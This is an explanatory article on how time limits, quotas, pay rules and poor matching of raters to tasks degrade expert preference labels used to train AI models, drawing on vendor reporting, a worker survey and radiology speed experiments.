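# How Throughput Pressure Degrades Expert Labeling for Alignment Training Data

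## How expert labels are made and what they are used for

Expert labeling is paid work in which doctors, programmers, lawyers and other specialists judge, compare or correct what AI models write, so that developers can train models on those judgments. It is part of alignment, the effort within AI development to get models to behave as people want. The specialists are called raters, annotators or labelers, and many of them work through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell the results to AI developers. Because specialists are scarce and developers want many labels, the work comes with throughput pressure, which is any demand for more labels per hour or per dollar, whether through a timer, a quota, pay per task or a sudden hiring drive. How much harm that pressure can do depends on how a label is made and what it is used for.

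### From a comparison to a trained model

In a hypothetical item, a user taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Response A is three sentences long. It advises against ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and it suggests asking the clinic about paracetamol. Response B is four warm, well-organized paragraphs long and approves a low dose of ibuprofen with food for a few days. A rater reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

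A pharmacist should pick A easily. Someone with no medical training may well pick B because it is longer, friendlier and more confident. A rater can judge these surface cues without knowing the subject, and the label doesn't record whether they decided the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, gives a real example. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, who no longer held the office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and are worth checking. The rater preferred the second response, which is correct but also longer and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

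Comparisons come in the middle of a longer process, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model to imitate ideal answers that people have written. These answers are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or safety, there is rarely one correct response. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write a perfect one.

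The developer next fits a reward model to the collected labels. This is typically a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number: a question and a response go in, and a score comes out. To connect scores with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

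Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The multiplier β represents the rater's reliability. Liu and colleagues leave it out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, while *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) includes it in the formula.

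Suppose the true rewards are 2 for response A and 1 for response B. A rater with β = 0 picks A half the time. With β = 1 the chance rises to 73 percent, and with β = 5 to 99.3 percent. Over a thousand comparisons with this gap, the three raters would produce about 500, 269 and 7 wrong labels.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model currently scores the preferred response at 1 and the rejected one at 2, then (with β at 1) it assigns the recorded label a probability of 27 percent, and fitting raises the first score and lowers the second. Since β and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, they cannot be estimated separately from the labels alone. For example, raters with β = 0.5 who face a true gap of 1 choose the better response 62 percent of the time. A developer who assumes β = 1 will infer a gap of 0.5 from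 their labels but will still rank the two responses correctly. Using one β for all raters and questions is a simplification, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman argue that reliability varies with both.

Finally, the developer trains a second model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, against the reward model. The second model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Liu and colleagues explain that developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because otherwise the training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the responses. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. With either approach, a label about warfarin affects responses to questions that no rater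 saw. If raters have mostly rewarded reassurance, the model will tend to produce more of it, including about other drugs.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

As long as β is zero or more, the formula never makes a rater more likely to choose the worse response than the better one. Within that range, β changes only how often the rater makes a mistake. The formula describes random error well, meaning mistakes unrelated to the response's features or to other raters' mistakes. When errors are random, collecting more labels makes the majority vote more accurate. If each rater of the warfarin item has a 30 percent chance of clicking on the wrong response through inattention, a majority vote of five raters is wrong about 16 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

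When raters share an error, adding more of them makes a wrong answer more likely and makes it look more certain. If response B's confident tone instead misleads raters who know no pharmacology, so that each has a 70 percent chance of preferring it, a majority of five will be wrong 84 percent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 percent. Where each pair of responses gets only one label, the developer averages across pairs when fitting the reward model, and the same arithmetic applies. Errors in different directions cancel out, while a shared preference for confident prose ends up in the scores.

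Developers have two basic ways to judge labels, and they differ in which of these errors they can detect. The first is agreement, which is how often raters give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement can overstate reliability because two raters who flip coins will agree on about half of all two-way comparisons. Statisticians therefore often use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its maximum possible value. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 items and each picks the left-hand response half the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If both pick the left-hand response nine times out of ten, the agreement expected by chance is 82 percent, and the same 80 items give a kappa slightly below zero.

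Random error lowers agreement. Shared error can raise it, since five raters who all fall for response B agree perfectly.

The medical dataset in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard real agreement figures are to interpret. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 health questions with paired responses from public collections, where mostly ordinary users had already picked the response they preferred, and obtained three new physician labels for each pair. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, with a kappa of 0.47. Any two physician labels therefore agreed about 70 percent of the time. Physicians matched the users' original choices less often, 60 to 64 percent of the time, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. They may be right, but the match rate would also be lower if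 users simply made more random errors than physicians, with no common leaning. Demonstrating shared error would require showing which way the users leaned.

Disagreement between raters is not always an error. In HealthBench, a test of medical AI, a language model grades responses to health questions against written criteria. A companion dataset records physicians' own decisions on whether a response meets a given criterion, so that the model's grading can be compared with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the 60,896 physician judgments in that dataset. The doctors split in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. Most of the rest was specific to the individual case and remained unexplained.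 When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for questions with no uncertainty, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. If a vendor's agreement figures fall, the cause may therefore be worse questions rather than worse raters.

Vendors also test raters with gold items, which have trusted answers and are mixed into ordinary work. If a senior pharmacist has determined that response A is right, the vendor can detect the mistake of picking B even if every rater makes it. Gold items can therefore expose shared errors, provided the trusted answer doesn't contain them. When there are few gold items, raters can easily pass by luck. A rater who guesses on every comparison has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four out of five right. With twenty gold items and the same 80 percent pass mark, the chance falls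 to about 0.6 percent, but the vendor pays for twenty judgments that add no new labels. Gold items also test only the topics they cover, so a rater who passes on anticoagulants may still be unreliable on infant vaccines.

### What specialists produce besides comparisons

A growing part of the work is writing instead of choosing between A and B. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a Mercor recruit who, along with hundreds of others, wrote prompts that a user might type, then ideal responses to them, then criteria for judging any response, which the industry calls rubrics. Each task took several hours. Developers use rubrics in training and in testing, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing them to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

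Two doctors may reply differently to the same patient and both be right, so comparing a response with a single reference answer would penalize good care. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, therefore uses a separate rubric for each case. A language model drafts the criteria, each with a weight between −20 and 20, and physicians revise them until they approve, removing anything that merely repeats the original doctor's wording.

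Lyu and colleagues applied much the same procedure to training data. A language model drafted criteria for each of the 7,034 pairs, one physician corrected them, and a second physician audited the result, sending disputed rubrics back for another round. Three quarters of the rubrics passed on the first attempt. Training on the resulting data raised a small open model's score on the hard portion of HealthBench from 5.2 to 22.9 percent, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it favors a model trained on them. The 111 physicians spent 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, an average of a little over five minutes and about $2.16 per item, with the time split between at least two physicians. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the time per item, so their results cannot show whether ten minutes would have produced better rubrics.

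AI companies sought out specialists because ordinary ratings had disappointed them. A longer Chinese version of the Verge report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes an industry worried about a plateau. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, and a model can use that check to improve by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, and AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on having professionals write them. Specialists are also needed for a simpler reason, which the warfarin item illustrates. When both responses are fluent and polite, the difference between them is whether they are true, which laypeople are badly placed to judge.

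Advertised pay gives some idea of how scarce experts are. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Advertised rates are meant to attract recruits and may not be a good guide to typical earnings; the physicians in the ClinAlign project earned a small fraction of the lawyers' advertised rate. Still, at anything near these rates, buyers have an obvious reason to want more labels from each paid hour.

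### Two routes from pressure to a bad label

Throughput pressure can damage the warfarin label in two ways. One is by giving a qualified rater less time. The vendor can send the item to a pharmacist but allow forty seconds for a judgment that would have taken four minutes. The pharmacist has the knowledge but may skim, miss the word "warfarin" in the question, or settle for whichever response looks more thorough.

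The alternative is to relax matching, the practice of giving each item to a rater who has the knowledge needed to judge it. When too few pharmacists are available, the item goes to a nurse, then to a biologist, then perhaps to a tax lawyer. Any of them who lacks the necessary pharmacology is an out-of-field rater on this item, even if they are an expert in another field. They can't make up for a missing fact by reading more slowly, though they might if they have enough time to look it up.

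Haste and poor matching can each produce both random and shared errors. Hurried specialists who fall back on length and polish make the same mistake as each other, and out-of-field raters who know they lack the expertise may guess at random. The idea that haste mainly causes random slips and poor matching mainly causes shared mistakes is therefore only a reasonable guess.

The evidence for the two routes, haste and missing knowledge, has to be judged separately. An experiment that puts radiologists on a timer measures the effect of haste on people who know the subject, and its result does not carry over to a lawyer rating chest scans. A comparison of lay and specialist labels without a time limit measures only the effect of missing knowledge. Vendor reports are harder to use, because a hiring rush or a tighter quota can shorten the time per item and loosen the matching of labelers to items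 in the same week. If quality then drops, it is impossible to tell from the drop alone which change caused it, and therefore whether the labelers need more time per item or the items need different labelers.

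## How deadlines, pay and quotas put raters on tasks outside their field

Rushed work and poor matching of raters to tasks often occur together, because both let a vendor get through more items without hiring more specialists. Suppose a vendor has eight pharmacists who each work eight hours a day, and a client sends it 480 questions about medicines daily. The pharmacists can spend eight minutes on each question. Then the client launches a new product and starts sending 1,000 questions a day. Recruiting more pharmacists is slow and expensive. In the meantime, the vendor can cut the time per question to under four minutes, or it can keep the eight minutes and find other raters for the 520 questions the pharmacists can't reach. Those questions will tend to go to whoever is free.

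A rater who gets the warfarin question this way can still prevent a bad label if the vendor lets raters skip items they aren't qualified to judge. Raters are often a better guide to the limits of their own knowledge than the software that assigns the work. But every skipped question goes back into the queue for the same eight pharmacists. The vendor can clear that queue without hiring a ninth pharmacist by removing the skip option, so that raters have to answer the questions they would have skipped.

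Google's outside raters have described most of this sequence since 2023. Google buys their work from contractors such as Appen, Accenture, Telus and GlobalLogic, and says that these companies set pay and hours and assign tasks.

### Three-minute deadlines in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to add similar technology to its products, including its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. In *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that six contract workers said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex during the race. They judged answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, in which they had no expertise. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour.

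Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and they didn't need to check facts rigorously when rating helpfulness. One sample answer about who Michael Jackson was misdated the film *Moonwalker* by five years, which was classed as a minor mistake. That seems reasonable for a question about a singer, but another example in the guidelines was about finding the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A small numerical error there could matter a great deal, and a quick search is a weaker safeguard.

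At Accenture, workers' job was to write as many responses for Bard as possible each day. They might write a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare one day and debug code the next.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, warned Congress in May 2023 that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews; Appen did not respond to Alba. Google also said that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Raters don't need to know pharmacology to judge an answer's tone, but Google's point doesn't apply to those whose instructions told them to look for inaccurate information.

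### GlobalLogic's hiring rush

In 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters", people with advanced degrees in particular fields, according to Business Standard's account of WIRED's reporting. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, follows one of the first 25, Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school teacher who started on May 1 of that year at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and when that wasn't enough it brought in staffing agencies. In January 2025 it had 1,800 raters, but that figure is not quite comparable with the first 25 because it appears to include generalists as well as super raters.

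Generalists started at $16 an hour. Super raters got $20 or more, usually because they had a master's degree or a doctorate, but Fraizer reports that they did the same kind of work. GlobalLogic was therefore paying extra for qualifications without always using them to assign tasks. Hiring practitioners would have cost far more. PYMNTS lists lawyers at $400 an hour, which is 20 times the lowest rate for super raters.

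The recruiters' methods also suggest that specialist knowledge was not the main criterion. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, about 90 outside firms helped with the hiring, and many sent LinkedIn messages to anyone whose profile mentioned writing, editing or a humanities doctorate. One recruiter promised the Monitor's reporter a job and pushed for a start date within the week. Teams grew from a dozen people to a few hundred.

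Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant at Vanderbilt University, worked on a question about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mold. Cooper rated grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. An English graduate is well placed to judge those three, but judging whether the advice about petri dishes was right takes a microbiologist.

Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist and one of these workers, said that a team of four completed 12,000 queries in four days. If the four split the work evenly and worked eight hours a day, each query got about 38 seconds. Another worker, in written testimony that seven colleagues cosigned, described close to a thousand tasks a day. Many of these tasks must have been trivial, because nobody can read and check a page of medical advice in half a minute. Still, at that pace raters have no time to look up what they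 don't know. One worker added that recruiters were desperate because the job burned people out quickly. If so, turnover would have made the shortage worse, because new recruits would have replaced people who had just learned the guidelines.

Pressure can also rise when a workforce shrinks. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025, and by May about 1,400 remained. Michael Bailey, a super rater, learned that his team's workload would increase and said the laid-off colleagues would have been useful. In February, two weeks after union members used the company's chat channels to circulate a survey on pay and conditions, GlobalLogic banned using those channels during working hours. Fraizer treats the ban as a move against the union. It may have affected the labels too, because asking a colleague is one of the easier ways for a rater to make up for being assigned an unfamiliar subject.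 Content moderators at the company are no longer allowed to ask each other too many questions, though they must maintain 97 percent accuracy.

That target implies that GlobalLogic scores its raters somehow. Neither GlobalLogic nor Google has published the results, and it is unclear what counts as a correct answer. If it means one that agrees with other raters, a team that shares a mistake could easily reach 97 percent. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and its executives did not respond to the Monitor's interview request.

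The best-known example of a mismatch between rater and task at the company comes from a September 2025 Guardian investigation, which Tangermann summarizes in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. A rater described pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The rater imagined someone who had just received the diagnosis sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing". Other raters with no special expertise were checking answers on architecture and astrophysics.

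### The end of the skip option

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip tasks outside their expertise. The guidelines for rating Gemini's responses read "If you do not have critical expertise", with coding and math as examples, "please skip this task". According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, Google then replaced this with "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to "someone better".

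This written instruction is the strongest evidence in the GlobalLogic case. Google has not disputed its wording, so it doesn't depend on the memory or mood of the people who spoke to reporters. It shows that a major developer knowingly gave up one form of matching raters to tasks, but not why. A growing backlog of specialist questions would explain the change, but that is an inference, and Google has described the matter differently.

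A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood, such as formatting. That depends on how Google records and uses the ratings. Given the two responses about warfarin and ibuprofen, a tax lawyer can honestly report that the longer, more dangerous one is better organized. That rating is accurate if Google stores it as a judgment of formatting, with the lawyer's note attached. But if the form asks for a single overall preference and nobody acts on the note, the rating favors the wrong advice. Google's statements don't cover what happens to the notes.

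Google's broader defense is that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems are working. It told Bloomberg much the same in 2023 and repeated the point to the Guardian in 2025. If that is accurate, a bad label from a GlobalLogic rater never reaches a reward model, though it could still lead Google to misjudge which version of Gemini is better.

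However, the word "directly" still allows for indirect influence, since even labels used for training normally reach the final model only through a reward model. Google also told Alba that raters used a sliding scale to provide "more precise feedback to improve these models". Levario's duties went beyond measurement and included rewriting responses and drafting instructions for training Google's products. The case is therefore good evidence that Google loosened the matching of tasks to raters' expertise, but weaker evidence that out-of-field ratings shaped Gemini through training.

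### What a slow or skipped item costs the rater

Even where raters are allowed to skip tasks, pay can discourage it. The fullest account of these incentives is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them at length.

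Many vendors attach an average estimated time to each type of task. A Telus rater said in an interview that the company paid only for the estimate, even if the work took longer. The rater judged whether YouTube videos broke the rules, and a video could last three hours while the estimate was five minutes. Someone who spends ten minutes on such a task gets paid for five, which cuts a wage of $14 an hour to $7.

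A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task with a one-hour limit expired if the rater went over, and the rater earned nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and weren't paid if they failed. The same person recalled five-minute tasks that involved reading, grading and commenting on a whole essay.

These rules most affect raters working outside their field, who have to look up what a specialist knows from memory. Time spent searching is unpaid or risks letting the task expire, so the easiest option is to judge the response by how it reads.

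When work is irregular, a rater who skips a task may be giving up paid work for an unpaid wait. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said that anyone paid them for this time. Still, more than 60 percent said that they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. Skipping for lack of time doesn't necessarily get a task to a rater who knows the subject better. Unless someone reroutes the task, the next rater has the same time limit and may know no more about the subject.

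The interviews also include cases where vendors did not use their workers' skills. A worker with a doctorate said their employer had recruited experts in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees. A GlobalLogic rater had become skilled at checking a model's factual accuracy, tone and grammar, but the assignments changed without warning, and the rater now gets completely different tasks each day.

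At Outlier, a reviewer who didn't know the field marked down a business specialist's response. According to the specialist, managers often suggested submitting more good work to raise one's average instead of appealing, because appeals took too much labor. The low mark stood, and the vendor avoided the expense of checking who was right.

Some of the pressure comes from competition between vendors. A worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a meeting where a manager in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project. Speed helps a vendor win work in that situation, and errors may not show up until much later.

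### How much weight the survey can bear

According to the survey, 87 percent of respondents are regularly assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training. Twenty percent said this happened several times a day, 26 percent several times a week and 37 percent at least once a month, while 13 percent said it never happened. The 87 percent appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", even those who get such a task only once a month. If "regularly" means several times a week or more, the figure is 46 percent.

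Raters can also lack training for tasks within their own field. An oncologist who has never seen a vendor's scoring guide is untrained for the task but can still judge the chemotherapy advice. Several of the complaints concern instructions of this kind. One fact checker in Florida said that guidelines often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work. If that guess is roughly right, much of the unusable work would remain even if raters were better matched to tasks.

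Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet estimated task times, and more than half of them, or at least a third of the whole sample, said the estimates were often too short to complete the task accurately. Even more respondents, 86 percent, described the metrics for staying in good standing as somewhat or very unclear. Raters who don't know how their employer weighs accuracy against speed may well favor speed, because a timer makes it visible.

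These percentages probably overstate how common the problems are, because people content with the job had little reason to spend ten minutes on the survey. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tried the questionnaire out on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it around worker networks between April and July 2025. It was open to adults in the United States who had done this kind of work in the previous six months. On the form, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the two groups told people that participation was voluntary and that one goal was to support organizations "working to build worker power". Nobody can say how large the overstatement is, since no full list of data workers exists from which to draw a random sample. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, an average of fewer than six people per vendor, so the survey is of little use for comparing most companies.

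The press accounts have a similar weakness, and they are not fully independent of each other. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, appears in both Fraizer's article and the Guardian's investigation, and Levario and Bailey were union organizers. Fear has the opposite effect because it keeps some people silent. GlobalLogic fired both organizers. In June 2023, Appen dismissed six workers, who alleged retaliation for organizing after Stackhouse's letter to Congress. They had their jobs back by the end of the month.

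A more basic limitation is that neither the survey nor the news reports measured whether the labels were right. Raters who feel rushed may still be accurate, and raters working outside their field may make mistakes they don't notice and so can't report. The testimony does establish that these conditions exist at several large vendors. People at different companies gave similar accounts, which also match the written guidelines, so the testimony is hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few unhappy employees.

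### Projects that start and stop overnight

Since about 2025, much of the news coverage has shifted to platforms that recruit professionals for single projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them and says pay can reach $150 an hour or more. These companies compete on the quality of their experts, and some of the matches between experts and tasks look sensible. For example, Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, mentions a video editor who captions and rates video clips for Mercor.

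The pace of the projects puts the match between raters and tasks at risk. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor recruit, under the pseudonym Katya, who had worked in content marketing before AI automated much of that field. To be hired, Katya had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Two days after Katya started, the project paused without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had ended.

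Mercor offered Katya another job within days. The introductory video call was set for 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the contract was signed. The job was to evaluate chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. Katya, who had been counting on the first project for an apartment deposit, accepted and worked until unable to stay awake.

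A professional writer is a reasonable fit for judging tone and whether a chatbot follows instructions, so this is not a clear case of mismatch, but it shows how little time there can be to check for one. A vendor that fills a project in an evening has to choose among the people who answer, and someone who has just lost an income has good reason to accept work on any subject. Exhaustion then makes raters hurry, on top of any mismatch between them and the task.

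Mercor's total payments also suggest that contractors' earnings are irregular or modest. The daily total The Star reported averages roughly $133 per contractor, or about three hours' work at $45 an hour, the minimum rate in the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor.

Mercor has also cut pay when moving people to a new project. It defended one such cut by saying the new project offered steadier task volumes and let people work more hours each week. That may suit someone with no other income, but a practicing doctor or lawyer has little use for more hours at a lower rate, so such cuts could gradually drive away the specialists who are hardest to replace.

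Unpaid preparation may have a similar effect. More than half of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey said they were not paid for the tests that qualify them for jobs, and 56 percent of the independent contractors were not paid for training. The sociologist Antonio Casilli makes the same complaint in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which also cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform, including 7.8 unpaid hours. A qualification test is one of the few chances a vendor has to find out what a rater knows, and people with well-paid alternatives have the least reason to take one for free.

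In extreme cases, tasks seem not to be matched to raters' expertise at all. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, a report on a 2025 event about labor rights, mentions data workers with no medical experience who had to review videos of surgery. More often, it is unclear whether a task falls outside a rater's field. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) recounts how Mercor invited a science journalist in November 2026 to join what it calls its Generalist Expert network. Its members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. A well-read generalist may be the right person for a logic puzzle. But a question about drug doses can also look like a test of general reasoning, and then it matters whether the generalist is allowed to pass it to someone else.

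## What less time does to a qualified rater's labels

Many of the raters who complained about deadlines were also judging subjects they didn't know. To measure the harm from haste alone, a study has to vary the time while holding expertise fixed. The closest evidence comes from radiology, where the people making the judgments are clearly qualified. Like a rater, a radiologist works through a queue and records a judgment on each item, and a colleague can check the same images later. The comparison is loose, because radiologists' mistakes can kill patients and they write reports instead of choosing between two responses.

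### How accuracy depends on time

Psychologists describe the relationship between time and accuracy with a speed-accuracy curve. A rater who has only just opened an item can do no better than guess. Accuracy then climbs, quickly at first and more slowly later, until it levels off at a ceiling that depends on the rater's knowledge and the clarity of the item. For a choice between two responses, a simple version of the curve is:

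P(correct) = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−(t − d) / τ))

Here t is the time spent, d is the reading time before the rater has learned anything useful, c is the ceiling on accuracy, and τ sets how slowly accuracy rises. Until t reaches d, the rater is guessing and is right with probability 0.5.

Suppose a pharmacist labels two items. In the easy one, both responses are short, and one recommends ten times the normal dose in its first sentence. In the hard one, both responses fill a page and differ only in whether they lower the dose for a patient with kidney disease. The values in the table are invented. The easy item has a ceiling of 98 percent, a d of 5 seconds and a τ of 15 seconds, and the hard item has a ceiling of 90 percent, a d of 20 seconds and a τ of 90 seconds.

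| Time allowed | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80% | 50% |
| 40 seconds | 93% | 58% |
| 1 minute | 97% | 64% |
| 2 minutes | 98% | 77% |
| 4 minutes | 98% | 87% |
| 8 minutes | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the limit from four minutes to two doesn't change the rater's score on the easy item but lowers it by 10 points on the hard one. Cutting it to forty seconds lowers the scores by 5 and 29 points, respectively. A deadline does harm only when more time would still quickly improve the rater's labels, so a limit that is harmless for one item can do serious damage on another.

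Average accuracy can hide the errors that less time causes on hard items. If nine items out of ten are easy, cutting a pharmacist's time per item from four minutes to two lowers overall accuracy by about one point, and a vendor watching only the average might call the change a success. But the pharmacist's error rate on hard items, which are the reason for hiring a pharmacist, has risen from 13 to 23 percent.

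The curve can also start below 50 percent. In the warfarin example, the dangerous response is longer and friendlier, so a first impression may favor it. If a pharmacist's first impression is right only 30 percent of the time, and the other values are those of the hard item, accuracy after forty seconds is 42 percent. A majority vote of 25 such pharmacists would pick the wrong response about four times in five. With four minutes each, the same pharmacists would be right 85 percent of the time. Haste can therefore cause specialists to make the same error rather than scattered ones, if they have only surface cues to go on when time runs out.

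### Radiologists at double speed

In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues directly tested the effect of a shorter time limit at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) reports that a specialist with more than 25 years' experience chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 scans at their usual pace, which averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan, and another 12 of similar difficulty in half their usual time.

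The five made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10 percent) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27 percent) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried. If speed made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Treating the 120 reports as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 30 percentage points for the increase. But the reports weren't independent, because two of the radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* covers a review of the debate by Muroff and Berlin, who object that many studies of speed rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. That criticism applies here, and Sokolovskaya and colleagues called their own study a pilot and recommended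 a larger one at several hospitals.

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment for the claim that doubling the examination rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25 percent, but the original figures don't support that number. The miss rate rose by about 17 percentage points, or 167 percent in relative terms. Iannessi and colleagues may have mistaken the error rate at the faster speed, 26.6 percent, for the increase. The difference matters to anyone setting a quota, because a 25 percent relative increase would raise a 10 percent miss rate to only 12.5 percent, rather than 26.6 percent.

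Five of the 16 misses at the faster pace were on the simplest scans. This doesn't contradict the idea that deadlines mainly damage hard items, because the specialist graded the scans by how complicated the findings were and whether earlier scans existed for comparison, not by how long they take to search. A radiologist has to look through all of a CT scan's many images before calling it normal. Similarly, the one false sentence in a long, fluent response to a medical question may be obvious to a pharmacist, but only if the pharmacist reads far enough to reach it.

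Other research on radiologists' errors supports this explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) attributes 60 to 80 percent of errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist never noticed an abnormality that was visible in hindsight. It also describes Kim and Mansfield's classification of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical center. In 42 percent of them the radiologist overlooked something visible, and in another 22 percent the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. Lack of knowledge accounted for 3 percent, according to the version that Iannessi and colleagues reproduce. Specialists who err have usually failed to look at or notice something they would have understood, and a shorter deadline makes that more likely. A rater who finds a false claim in response A and picks B without checking it for a worse one makes the same mistake as a radiologist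 who stops looking after finding one abnormality.

Specialists still make errors when they have more time. Brady puts the everyday error rate in radiology at 3 to 5 percent and the average in retrospective studies at about 30 percent. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three specialists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, the same kind of scan as in the New Jersey experiment, without seeing the first reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report 26 percent of the time and with their own 32 percent of the time. So the highest accuracy to expect on such items is well below 100 percent, and a single reviewer's verdict on what counts as a miss is uncertain. In the New Jersey experiment, an experienced radiologist judged the reports from both speeds. A harsh or lenient reviewer would have shifted both miss rates, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than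 either rate alone.

In an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues, however, fourteen radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. They reported on 90 images in three batches of 30, each at a different speed. Nearly all of them managed to halve their reporting time, but they said they couldn't have kept up that pace. A reader in a hurry may be less willing to call an image abnormal, which reduces false alarms but can also cause misses. Counting only one of these errors would therefore make time pressure look purely harmful or purely helpful.

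### Daily volume and shift length

Studies of ordinary hospital work are far larger than these experiments, but they often measure how much radiologists read, or for how long, instead of how fast. A radiologist who reads 80 scans in a shift instead of 40 may have worked twice as fast or twice as long, so the number of scans alone doesn't show whether each one got less time.

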